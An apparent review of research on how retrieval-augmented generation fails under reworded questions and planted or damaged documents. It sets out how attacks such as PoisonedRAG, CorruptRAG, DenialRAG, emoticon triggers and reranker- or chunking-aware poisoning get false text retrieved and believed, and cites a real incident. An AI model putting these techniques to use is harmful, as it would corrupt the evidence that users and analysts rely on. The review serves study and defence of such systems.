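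Reranking worked better. It improved retrieval by 16.56% on reworded questions and 7.40% on originals, and answers by 8.50% and 1.83% respectively. This reduced the difference between reworded and original questions but did not remove it. A reranker can move a passage back up after it has dropped from fourth to fortieth, provided the retriever returns at least forty passages, but it cannot recover one the retriever did not return.

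### Keyword search and newer retrievers

BM25, an older search method that doesn't use embeddings, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* compares it with dense retrievers, which use embeddings, and concludes that BM25 withstands typing errors better, while dense retrievers withstand redundant wording better. Its detailed results support the second conclusion more clearly than the first. The table gives Recall@5 for the dense retriever BGE Base and the plain version of BM25, with relative losses calculated from the published scores.

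| Questions | Retriever | Original | Typos in 25% of words | Redundant wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | BGE Base | 71.8% | 47.8% (loss 34%) | 66.9% (loss 7%) |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8% | 41.9% (loss 31%) | 44.7% (loss 26%) |
| Natural Questions | BGE Base | 64.6% | 34.4% (loss 47%) | 55.1% (loss 15%) |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9% | 17.1% (loss 52%) | 23.6% (loss 34%) |
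| BioASQ (biomedical) | BGE Base | 36.1% | 27.8% (loss 23%) | 33.0% (loss 8%) |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2% | 29.9% (loss 34%) | 25.0% (loss 45%) |

BM25 loses fewer percentage points to typos on the first two datasets, but on Natural Questions this is because its score was lower to begin with. On BioASQ it loses more, both in percentage points and as a share of its original score. Redundant wording lowers its performance on every dataset, presumably because each extra word can match the wrong passage. One rewrite, for example, turned a short question about the date of the Cannes film festival into a long sentence about filmmakers, cinema and "the picturesque city of Cannes".

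BM25 beat the other retriever by nine points on clean biomedical questions but trailed it by eight when the wording was redundant, so an operator cannot tell from these figures which method to choose. An operator who tested only clean questions would pick BM25, then get worse retrieval if users wrote wordy questions.

The same study separated the generator's sensitivity from the retriever's by giving generators only correct documents. They mostly recovered from the lighter dose of typos, which had hurt them badly when they worked from memory. Redundancy and ambiguity were different. On BioASQ they harmed the answers even with the right documents in the prompt, so better retrieval would not have been enough. (Some of the "ambiguous" rewrites replace a word such as "rapper" with "artist", which arguably changes the question.)

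Many newer retrievers build on large language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found that these tolerate misspellings better than the earlier generation. Synonyms still caused problems across model families, as did paraphrases on some datasets, especially those with short questions. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models tended to be more robust. Typing errors may therefore matter less than they did, but an analyst who writes "outage" where the reports use "failure" can still get different evidence.

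### One inserted symbol

In *EmoRAG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed what was retrieved without changing the question's words. They added an emoticon, a small face made of keyboard characters, to the question and planted five texts containing the same emoticon in a collection of millions, which requires write access. With a single emoticon at the start of the question, the retriever Contriever returned almost exactly the planted texts, whatever the question was about. The F1 score, which here measures how closely the retrieved set matches the planted one, was above 0.92 on all three datasets. Without the emoticon, Contriever returned none of the planted texts.

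About 83% of the 96 emoticons tested worked almost perfectly, but only if the question and the planted texts contained the same emoticon. An emoticon placed only at the end was ineffective. Ordinary emojis were much less effective, probably because they are common enough for the models to have learned them.

Zhou and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that rare tokens have unusual embeddings, which can dominate the vector of a short text. A plot of the embeddings supports this, showing that questions with emoticons form a tight cluster. The second is that a symbol at the start shifts the position of every later word. This is less convincing, because any opening word would do the same, yet the friendly openings in the study by Cao and colleagues did far less damage. Many recent models also encode the distance between words rather than their absolute positions.

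Retrievers with 7 billion or more parameters were the most affected, with F1 scores of 1.00, whereas Li and colleagues found that size generally helps. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Retrievers should ignore misspellings as noise, but an emoticon that appears in both the question and a text is a real match, even though retrievers give it too much weight, and a larger model may be better at detecting it.

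A smaller experiment is more relevant to accidental changes to a question. Adding emoticons to the questions in four standard retrieval datasets also made the ordinary results worse. Someone who pastes a question with emoticons from a chat window could therefore lose good evidence even with no attacker involved.

### Systems that decide when to search

The systems discussed so far run one search per question. An adaptive RAG system decides whether to search and may search several times, so the question's wording can affect each of those decisions. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tests two such designs. DRAGIN monitors the probabilities and attention weights inside the model and searches when they suggest uncertainty. Search-o1 lets the model write search queries as it reasons.

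The researchers used six sets of questions. Each question had six machine-made variants, and 100 questions per set also had two rewrites by people. The human rewrites flipped the system's decision on whether to search in up to 55% of cases. On one dataset, the flip rate was 44.6% with random sampling switched off and 45.5% at the usual setting, so random variation between identical runs is not the main cause.

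A flip does not always matter. If the model can answer correctly without searching, a search only adds delay, unless it retrieves something misleading. Skipping a necessary search is worse, and with spelling errors this happened in up to 9.4% of cases.

Accuracy also fell. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require linking several facts, the model QwQ-32B scored 63.4% on the original questions and 50.6% on versions with spelling errors. But the misspellings were severe. One question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme", which has more errors than most people would make when typing. The human rewrites are more realistic, although the writers were language-technology researchers who had seen the answers. The effect of these rewrites was also less consistent. With Contriever as the retriever, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.4%, but in another comparison of the same model and dataset,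 it fell only from 61.0% to 57.1%.

Small differences can grow over the course of a multi-step search. One question asked which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. The system's first two searches were almost identical for the original question and a human rewrite, and they found relevant evidence. In the third search, the system looked for the second director's birth year when given the original, but when given the rewrite it looked again for the director's name and failed to find relevant evidence. Its fourth search for the rewrite added the word "korean", a guess that nothing in the question supports. Because each query depended on the results of the previous one, the two runs did not converge again.

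Jang and colleagues describe a causal chain from wording to drifting searches, missed documents and wrong answers. Their evidence is correlational and weakens along the chain. Query drift was closely related to divergence in the retrieved documents (an absolute correlation of 0.75), but less closely to whether the system missed necessary documents (0.35). Missed documents were even more weakly related to lost accuracy (0.20). Drift clearly changes what the system reads but explains only part of the loss in accuracy.

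### Training for consistent answers

One response is to accept that the evidence will vary and make the answer less sensitive to that variation. A system can do this when it answers, by rewording the question and comparing the results. Zhou and colleagues found that using five paraphrases, each with its own search and answer, largely removed the effect of the emoticons but required a lot of computation. More paraphrases do not necessarily help. In *CQC-RAG* (2026), which checks answers for consistency across rewrites, accuracy on TriviaQA was 60.29% with two rewrites and 59.26% with ten.

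With training, most of that work happens before anyone asks a question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) first generates paraphrases of each question and compares the five documents retrieved for each paraphrase. It measures their similarity by Jaccard overlap, the number of documents two sets share divided by the number of distinct documents across both. Two sets of five that share three documents score 3/7, or 43%. Average overlap on six datasets ranged from 27% to 52%, so paraphrases typically shared only two or three documents out of five.

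Average accuracy nevertheless stayed fairly stable. The paraphrases were fluent and contained no deliberate errors, which may explain why this result differs from the losses that Cao and colleagues report. A stable average can also hide many changes in individual answers, as it did in Buskila's medical test. Giving every paraphrase the same documents raised agreement between answers on TriviaQA from 77.8% to 88.5%, and the remaining disagreement came from the generator.

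The training method, Con-RAG, rewards the generator for agreeing with itself. For each question it takes n paraphrases, retrieves documents separately for each, and has the model write g answers to each. The reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to the answers for all the other paraphrases:

rᵢⱼ = 1 / ((n − 1)g) · Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ), summed over every paraphrase u ≠ i and every answer m

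In this formula, o is an answer and sim is BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases. With six paraphrases and four answers each, every answer could be compared with the 20 answers to the other paraphrases, but the training uses only three of them, chosen at random, to save computing time. An optimisation algorithm then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. On datasets with short answers, a second reward measures overlap with the correct answer.

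The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement is the extent to which answers to different paraphrases conveyed the same information, as judged by a model.

| Dataset | Document overlap | Agreement before → after | Exact match before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% → 73.6% | 37% → 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% → 77.8% | 28% → 39% |
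| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% → 72.3% | 8% → 23% |

The gains are large, but the accuracy gains are not due to consistency alone, because this training also used the correct answers. Questions with long answers test the main idea more fairly, because the only reward was for agreement. Agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% on ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, and from 53.2% to 59.3% on Natural Questions. Judged accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on ELI5 and fell from 61% to 59% on Natural Questions. So the method can make answers more consistent without making them much less accurate, at least in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and on paraphrases that another model wrote.

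Answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the trained model's answers agreed 72.3% of the time but exactly matched the reference only 23% of the time. Even allowing for correct answers worded differently from the reference, many of the consistent answers must have been wrong.

Con-RAG also leaves the retriever unchanged. In the regulator's example, one wording would still retrieve the report on service intervals and the other the report on oil tests. A generator trained for consistency might learn to write only about moisture, the one finding that both sets of passages contain. The two briefings would match, but each would omit a finding from its own evidence. An analyst who reworded the question as a check would get the same answer twice and have no sign that the evidence had changed.

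## How planted and altered documents reach the model

Changes to the collection can alter the evidence even when the analyst's question stays the same. Zou and colleagues set out two conditions that a planted text must meet to change an answer. The text must be among the top k passages for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must produce the attacker's answer when given the text (the generation condition).

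Their comparison of simpler attacks shows that neither condition is enough alone. They planted five texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, and the system retrieved five passages for each one.

| Planted text | Share of planted texts retrieved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but makes no claim | 100% | 3% |
| Makes the false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Does both | 96% | 97% |

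The false claim alone succeeded more often than its retrieval rate might suggest, because one or two false passages out of five can be enough. On HotpotQA, it filled 99% of the places by itself, presumably because a false statement about a subject shares many words with a question about it. Korn's unoptimised false passage also reached the top ten more than half the time, so the retrieval condition is often easy to meet.

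### Why a large collection gives little protection

The collection in that test held 2,681,468 genuine passages, so the five planted texts for a question made up about one passage in 536,000. If the system had picked five passages at random, the chance of including even one of them would have been about 1 in 107,000. But a retriever ranks passages by score, and a planted text gets in whenever fewer than k passages score higher:

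rank(p) = 1 + (number of passages that score above p), and the retriever returns p if rank(p) ≤ k

Suppose the regulator's analyst asks why the Northgate transformer failed, the system retrieves five passages, and a forged report scores 0.80.

| Collection | Genuine passages above 0.80 | Rank of the forgery | Retrieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 passages | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| The same, plus a million passages on other subjects | 3 | 4 | Yes |
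| The same 160,000, plus two more good reports on the Northgate failure | 5 | 6 | No |

The million extra passages make no difference because none of them ranks high enough to reach the top five. Genuine passages about the same narrow point do protect against planted ones, so questions that only one or two documents address, which make up much of an analyst's work, are more exposed than widely covered ones.

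Zou and colleagues also tested a collection about eight times as large, with 21,015,324 passages from Wikipedia. For the same Natural Questions targets, the planted texts filled 95% of the retrieved places, compared with 96% in the smaller collection, and the attack success rate was 95%, compared with 97%.

Specialist collections are also vulnerable. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 225 combinations of medical collection, retriever, question set and planted information, and found that retrievers accurately returned the planted documents to anyone who asked the attacker's chosen questions. A 2024 version of the study describes three collections: about 126,000 textbook documents, 301,000 clinical reference documents and 2 million research abstracts. The planted information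 included invented personal data, invented diagnoses and passages written to answer general web and trivia questions, so it did not have to be relevant to the medical question.

Xian and colleagues explain this by how the planted document's vector differs from the question's. The difference tends to follow a pattern that keeps the two similar. A simple case shows how this is possible. If the question's vector is q and the extra information adds a vector d, the dot product is

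q · (q + d) = q · q + q · d

When d is nearly at right angles to q, the last term is close to zero, and the document scores almost as high as an exact copy of the question. The study focused on retrieval, so it supports the first condition but provides little evidence about how many medical answers would change.

### Five planted texts for five places

Zou and colleagues designed the PoisonedRAG attack to meet both conditions, and it succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question. The success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO when the generator was PaLM 2 and the attacker had no access to the retriever. The rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight generators. Access to the retriever's parameters added little, because the question alone predicts well what the retriever will return.

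The attack was also hard to notice. When Zou and colleagues ran 1,000 other questions against the poisoned collection, only 0.3% retrieved any planted text and no answers changed. An operator who checks the system with standard test questions would probably see nothing wrong.

Rewording the question with machine-written paraphrases offered modest protection. The share of planted texts retrieved fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO, and the attack success rate fell by 10 and 12 points respectively. Rewording can push a planted text out of the top-k results, as it can a genuine one, but these planted texts started well above the cutoff.

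The main limitation is that the planted texts filled nearly all of the five retrieved places, which created the one-sided context that Korn objects to. When the system retrieved 50 passages on HotpotQA, the planted texts made up about a tenth of the evidence. The success rate fell to 41%, or 43% for an attacker with the retriever's parameters, which is still high for such a small share. The generators were also older models, and the rates cover all target questions, including the 17% to 30% that the system did not answer correctly before the attack.

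The attack also depends on write access. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

### Retriever, retrieval depth and copies of the collection

In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) measured how much several design choices matter. They tested all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements, two passage sizes, two overlaps and two generators. For each question, they wrote a false passage and added it to one or both databases. They then used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice. The table gives the larger effects in percentage points.

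| Change | Chance of retrieving a planted passage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Dense retriever instead of BM25 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | Under 4.4 either way |
| Five passages retrieved instead of two | +9.2 | Under 4.4 either way |
| Adding a clean copy of the database | Under 4.0 either way | −4.4 |
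| Poisoning the second copy as well | Under 4.0 either way | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout as generator | Not applicable | +16.9 |

BM25 did worst, but the test put it at a disadvantage because each false passage opened with a sentence containing the question, and BM25 scores passages higher for word-for-word overlap. The retrievers might rank differently under an attack aimed at embeddings. The study also used only 100 pairs of similar questions from the two datasets.

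Retrieving more passages increased exposure here but reduced the attack's success in Zou and colleagues' test, because the attackers planted different numbers of texts. When there is one false passage, retrieving five passages instead of two gives it three more places in which to appear. When five false passages already fill the top five places, any further passages retrieved are ones the attacker did not plant. Retrieving more passages therefore raises the chance that the generator reads some false evidence but lowers the chance that it reads only false evidence. Pereira and colleagues found that the attack success rate often rose with the number of passages retrieved when the retriever was weak, though the average effect was small.

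Copies of a database matter because they all compete for the same top k places. Adding a second, clean copy alongside a poisoned database lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 points, and poisoning that copy too raised it by 6.2. Two poisoned copies were therefore only about 1.8 points worse than one, and most of the harm from replication came from losing the clean copy. For the regulator, a backup index protects answers only if forged reports stay out of it, and routine overnight synchronisation would copy them in.

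### What a reranker changes

PoisonedRAG did not include a reranker in its main tests. A retriever encodes the question and the passage separately and compares the resulting vectors, while a reranker processes both texts together. The reranker is therefore better positioned to detect a passage that matches the question's wording but is incoherent.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, had a retriever fetch 100 passages and a reranker keep the best five. They trained the reranker on 1,000 examples that contained no attacks. On 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with Llama 3 8B as the generator, reranking cut the share of the final five passages planted by the PoisonedRAG attack from 91% to 24%, and the attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. Accuracy under attack rose from 8.8% to 28.6%, compared with 37.4% for the same reranker without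 an attack. The success rates of two versions of CorruptRAG, an attack that relies more on persuasive framing, fell from about 85% to 3% and 27%.

Some of this protection may come from adding the question to every candidate passage before reranking, a step Yang and colleagues describe. This cancels the advantage of a planted text that already contains the question. An ordinary reranker used without this step may give less protection.

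The protection also shrinks when attackers expect a reranker. Yang and colleagues designed planted texts to rank highly with the reranker, and these succeeded 63.0% of the time without access to the reranker's parameters. With access, a few more character edits raised the rate to 72.2%, almost the same rate PoisonedRAG had achieved without a reranker. A single planted text of this type succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions and 31.6% of MS MARCO questions, both higher than the rates for five PoisonedRAG texts.

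An attacker could plausibly have access to the reranker, since many pipelines use public models. The attacker also does not need the exact model used in the pipeline. On HotpotQA, texts optimised against one reranker succeeded 72.8% of the time against that reranker and 65.8% of the time against another.

### What splitting documents changes

Most tests of poisoning insert a text directly as a searchable passage, but a real pipeline first cuts each document into pieces. The cut can separate the false claim from the words that match the question, leaving the claim in a piece that is hard for the search to find.

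Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measure this loss with a signal retention rate:

SRR = (highest score of any piece of the document) / (score of the whole document)

A rate near 1 means at least one piece matches the question as well as the whole document did. For PoisonedRAG, the median rate was 0.319 with passages of 128 characters (about 20 words), so a document that scored 0.90 as a whole would typically have a best piece scoring about 0.29. Nie and colleagues found that rerankers reliably promoted a piece only when the rate was at least 0.70.

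They then compared a pipeline that had only a retriever with one that also split documents and reranked the pieces. Across three datasets and six generators, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 84–93% to 12–17%. The success rate of Joint-GCG, an attack that optimises for the retriever and generator together, fell from roughly 90% to 27–37%. The comparison does not separate the effects of splitting and reranking because it adds both together.

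The size of the splitting effect is also uncertain. In the original PoisonedRAG, the false claim was about 30 words long, so the claim and the attached question should fit in a 512-character passage. PoisonedRAG's retention rate at that passage size should therefore be close to 1, but the published figures imply a median of about 0.71. Nie and colleagues may have tested longer documents. If so, their results apply less to an attacker who plants short notes than to one who plants a long report.

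Pereira and colleagues found no consistent difference between passages of 512 and 768 tokens. This is compatible with Nie and colleagues' result, because passages of that length are several times longer than the ones Nie and colleagues tested and would rarely split a short false text. Very short passages also remove context from genuine findings, so an operator would have little reason to choose 128 characters for security alone.

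Nie and colleagues also built an attack for pipelines that split documents and rerank the pieces. It spreads self-contained, relevant text through the document, so that some piece still works wherever the document is split. Its median retention rate was 0.807 at 128 characters, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the pipeline that had defeated PoisonedRAG. The attackers had public models of the same type as the victim's, but did not know exactly how the system split documents.

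"Late chunking" made even this attack less successful. In this method, the embedding model reads the whole document before the program divides it, so each passage's vector also reflects the surrounding text. At 128 characters, this lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points, though it stayed above 70%. Ordinary pipeline stages therefore give real protection against attacks written without them in mind, but much less against an attacker who has planned for them.

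An attacker can also split a false claim across several passages. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants passages that look harmless separately but lead the generator to a false conclusion when combined. This is a hostile version of the Northgate inference, where neither passage stated the conclusion. Retrieval is harder for the attacker because every necessary passage must reach the top k. If two passages each had an independent 90% chance, both would be retrieved 81% of the time. The attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time across three datasets and three generators, and it remained effective when genuine passages outnumbered planted ones by four to one. It is most useful against filters that inspect each passage alone.

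### Typing errors and other small damage

Small errors in a document can change the evidence without adding any new claim. Yang and colleagues describe one such attack, GARAG, which alters individual characters in documents relevant to the question. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (Cho, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack and treats these edits as a simulation of the errors found in real documents.

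If an error moves a passage's vector by a distance δ, the passage stays in the top k as long as its score exceeds that of the passage at rank k+1 by more than δ. The bound for reworded questions required a lead of 2δ, but here only the damaged passage's score changes. In the regulator's example, damage that moved the vector of the report on service intervals by less than 0.016 could not remove it from the top two.

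Unlike a misspelled question, a misspelled document affects every search until someone repairs it. If a scan misreads "Northgate" in a report, BM25 can no longer match the word that best identifies the report, and the embedding may shift enough for the report to drop out of the results. If the scan instead turns 14 failures into 74, nearly all the words are intact, so the retriever will probably still return the report and pass the wrong number to the generator. Either error does the most harm when no other document records the same fact.

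Yang and colleagues' attack shows how much a few characters can matter when an attacker chooses them to raise a planted text's rank. On Natural Questions, the edits changed an average of 5.33 characters, or 1.32% of the text, and raised the planted texts' share of the final five places from 56% to 84%. In a pipeline without a reranker, the same edits made almost no difference to retrieval (97% before and 96% after), and the attack success rate fell from 91.8% to 82.2%. The edits exploited one reranker's particular sensitivities, and random typing errors would rarely fall in the right places to do this. Accidental damage is more likely to lower a passage's rank than to raise it.

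### Cases outside the laboratory

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature displayed the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai had been spreading the story to feed false information to AI models, Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*. One post, quoted in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), dated the death to June 7 and gave JD Vance's age as 205.

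The claim seems to have passed from the forum to another website before reaching the answer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on the site WKNA49, alongside an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC citation made the claim look better supported than it was. DuckDuckGo said its search feature had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the result and planned updates.

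The falsehood more likely reached the model through retrieval than through training, although AdNews's description of the model as having absorbed the story could suggest training. The answer cited web pages, and Dellinger's article appeared only 18 days after the supposed death, which leaves little time to train and release a new model. The case also fits the earlier point about narrow questions. News organisations rarely publish articles saying that a president has not died of rabies, so the false pages may have had little direct competition.

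The incident shows that outsiders can get false text into a commercial system's answers without access to its software. The success rate is unknown because nobody counted the false stories that failed, and much of the coverage follows a single report by the news site Futurism. The story was also absurd enough to catch easily. A plausible false statement about a company's finances or a transformer's service history might go unnoticed for much longer.

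Other evidence suggests that such manipulation takes little text. A 404 Media story, excerpted in highplainsdem's (2026) *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, described research in which a user-written snippet as short as 13 words was often enough to manipulate AI search tools. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests because "often" does not give a success rate.

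Commercial motives may be more common than political or satirical ones. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning works much like the methods brands already use to appear in AI answers. A company that fills the web with favourable pages about its transformers is trying to get those pages retrieved, as an attacker would, though some of what it publishes may be true. Reddit took no action against r/poisonai because it considered the forum obvious satire. A human reader can usually recognise the joke from the forum's name and the surrounding posts, but a retriever may return the false sentence without either.

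## Why the generator accepts false evidence

A false passage in the prompt may contradict another passage or what the model learned in training (its parametric memory). Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) follows a common division into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts parametric memory, as when a forged report claims that moisture in the oil does not harm transformers. In an inter-context conflict, two passages disagree, perhaps about why the Northgate transformer failed. In an intra-memory conflict, parametric memory is itself inconsistent, and the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes.

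### Supplied text against parametric memory

Early experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts their training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer from their training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent false passages instead, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) attributes the models' greater resistance in the earlier experiment to crude editing. A passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original name, which gives a model some reason to reject it.

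The instructions given to the model affect whether it accepts false evidence even more than how the evidence is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, each with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. The last two columns come from a subset of 100 questions.

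| Model | Sentence and question only | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

When a document conflicts with the model's parametric memory, an instruction to answer only from the document settles the conflict by giving that memory no role. Most RAG prompts contain some version of this instruction because new evidence sometimes should override what the model learned before, as when a regulator corrects a report.

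Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false answers in the table often did not displace a correct one. Well-known facts were harder to displace. After GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it switched to the false one for 95% of the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and 71% of the most-viewed. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that how often a fact changes predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but the sample was poorly suited to detecting one because a film's director does not change. Either way, parametric memory can hardly help a model reject a false answer about Northgate's service history, which was never in the training data.

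Researchers studying models' internals have not found a simple way to control whether a model relies on its prompt or its training. Some attention heads (the components that each compute one set of attention weights) mainly carry information from the prompt, while others mainly recall facts from training. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes evidence that heads can swap these roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

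### What happens when someone alters the passages

Fasolino measured the damage from false evidence in a small but complete pipeline. He used simple rules to alter some of the three passages the retriever returned, and instructed the model to answer only from the context. In the table, "correct answers lost" is the fooled rate.

| Passages altered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 418 | 511 | 289 | 105 |
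| Correct answers lost | 0.4% | 35.7% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
| 95% interval for that share | 0.0–1.3% | 25.0–47.6% | 40.1–66.5% | 51.5–92.0% |
| Answers containing the false value | 0.0% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Answers declining to commit | 31.3% | 34.8% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

The system lost more than a third of its correct answers when one of its three retrieved passages was altered. Control runs help explain this loss. The model could answer 83.7% of the questions from its own knowledge, yet it scored zero with irrelevant passages because it always declined to answer. With clean passages its accuracy was only 77.6%, partly because it did not use that knowledge when the search missed the answer. For example, it knew which team Colin Kaepernick played for, but answered "Not enough information". Fasolino concludes that, under the instruction the model was given, the context replaces parametric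 memory instead of competing with it. Only the other passages can then contradict an altered one.

When all three passages were altered, the model declined to commit to an answer about four times as often as it repeated the false value, so "accepts" is too strong a word for much of its behavior. The rules used to alter the passages sometimes left clues, and one answer placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". An attacker who wrote consistent passages would avoid leaving such clues. But a refusal may be enough for an attacker who wants to keep a finding out of a briefing.

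These figures replace an earlier version of the study, several of whose claims Fasolino withdrew. The old program set the number of altered passages with this formula:

m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋)

Here k is the number of passages (three), p is the share to alter, and the brackets round down. When p is 0, m is still 1, so every run in the baseline, which was meant to be clean, contained an altered passage. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of edit. When set to alter all three passages, the number-swapping rule did so in only 6% of cases, because most passages contained no suitable number, while the negation rule did so in 37%. The ranking therefore compared edits that had done different amounts of damage. A third withdrawn claim, that unsupported statements became rarer under attack, relied on a measure that counted every refusal as supported.

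The new version is much more careful, but it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and 37 distinct questions, and Fasolino wrote ten of the passages in the index. The table's columns also contain different mixes of questions. With no passages altered, the model declined to answer 31.3% of the time, against 12.2% in a separate clean run, which suggests that passages the rules could not edit were also less informative. The results therefore support the upward trend better than they support the size of each step.

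### Why discrediting other passages works better than contradicting them

A planted passage usually has to compete with genuine ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack designed for this situation that plants one document per question. The document repeats the question, describes the correct answer as an error found in many outdated texts, and states that the latest data confirm the attacker's answer. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the two versions of the attack succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. A single PoisonedRAG document, which supports the false answer without trying to discredit the true one, succeeded 52% to 83% of the time.

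A short calculation shows why the extra claim could matter so much. Suppose four genuine passages give answer X and one planted passage gives answer Y. If each genuine passage is nine times as likely to give X when X is true as when Y is true, and the passages are independent, together they favour X by

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 to 1

Now suppose the planted passage adds that the answer changed from X to Y last month. Passages written before then would give X whether or not the change happened. Each is equally likely in both cases, so the four together favour X by

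1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 to 1

An ideal reader who knows that the genuine passages are old would no longer count them against the false one, however many there are. Nobody has shown that a generator performs such a calculation, but the explanation fits another CorruptRAG result. Adding more correct passages for questions from Natural Questions reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG document from 69% to 14%, but reduced the CorruptRAG rates only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%.

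It is often reasonable for the generator to prefer a passage that claims to be newer and better informed. If a 2026 report really does correct one from 2019, the analyst wants the generator to use the newer figure. But the generator usually has no evidence for the claim beyond the passage itself.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested the effect of the denial more directly. Their planted passage names the correct answer and invents a reason why earlier sources got it wrong. In one example about a television series, the passage claims that older episode counts treated a two-part finale as one episode. Removing the denial and leaving only support for the false answer lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three datasets and four models. Shortening the denial to a single sentence lowered it by only about 5 points. Passages that named the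 correct answer worked better than those that rejected it without naming it, even though naming it might be expected to help the model recall it.

### False evidence about health

Health questions should be a hard case for an attacker, since developers train models to resist medical misinformation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 49 questions about whether a treatment works. For each question, the models received one document at a time, either a web document that human assessors had rated as helpful or harmful, or a misleading document that a language model had written. The table shows how often GPT-5 gave the medically correct answer to neutrally worded questions.

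| Document supplied | COVID-19 (22 questions) | Other treatments (27 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 81.6% |
| Helpful | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Harmful, from the web | 80.2% | 43.4% |
| Helpful, with its facts inverted | 82.9% | 37.1% |
| Written from scratch to support the wrong answer | 31.1% | 2.6% |

On questions about ordinary treatments, one fabricated document took GPT-5 from mostly right to almost always wrong. The other five models did about as badly, scoring between 0.4% and 4.4%. The COVID-19 results were less extreme, perhaps because false claims about the pandemic were so widely corrected in public. This would fit Jeripity Venkata's finding that well-known facts are harder to displace.

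In tests on GPT-4.1, with questions whose wording leaned towards the truth, accuracy on ordinary treatments was 1.7% when the model saw only a fabricated document. Adding one genuine, helpful document raised it only to between 39% and 45%. Accuracy was close to 100% when eight of ten passages were helpful, and about 4% when eight were fabricated. None of these documents was written to discredit the others, as CorruptRAG's are, which may be why accuracy depended so much on which kind was in the majority.

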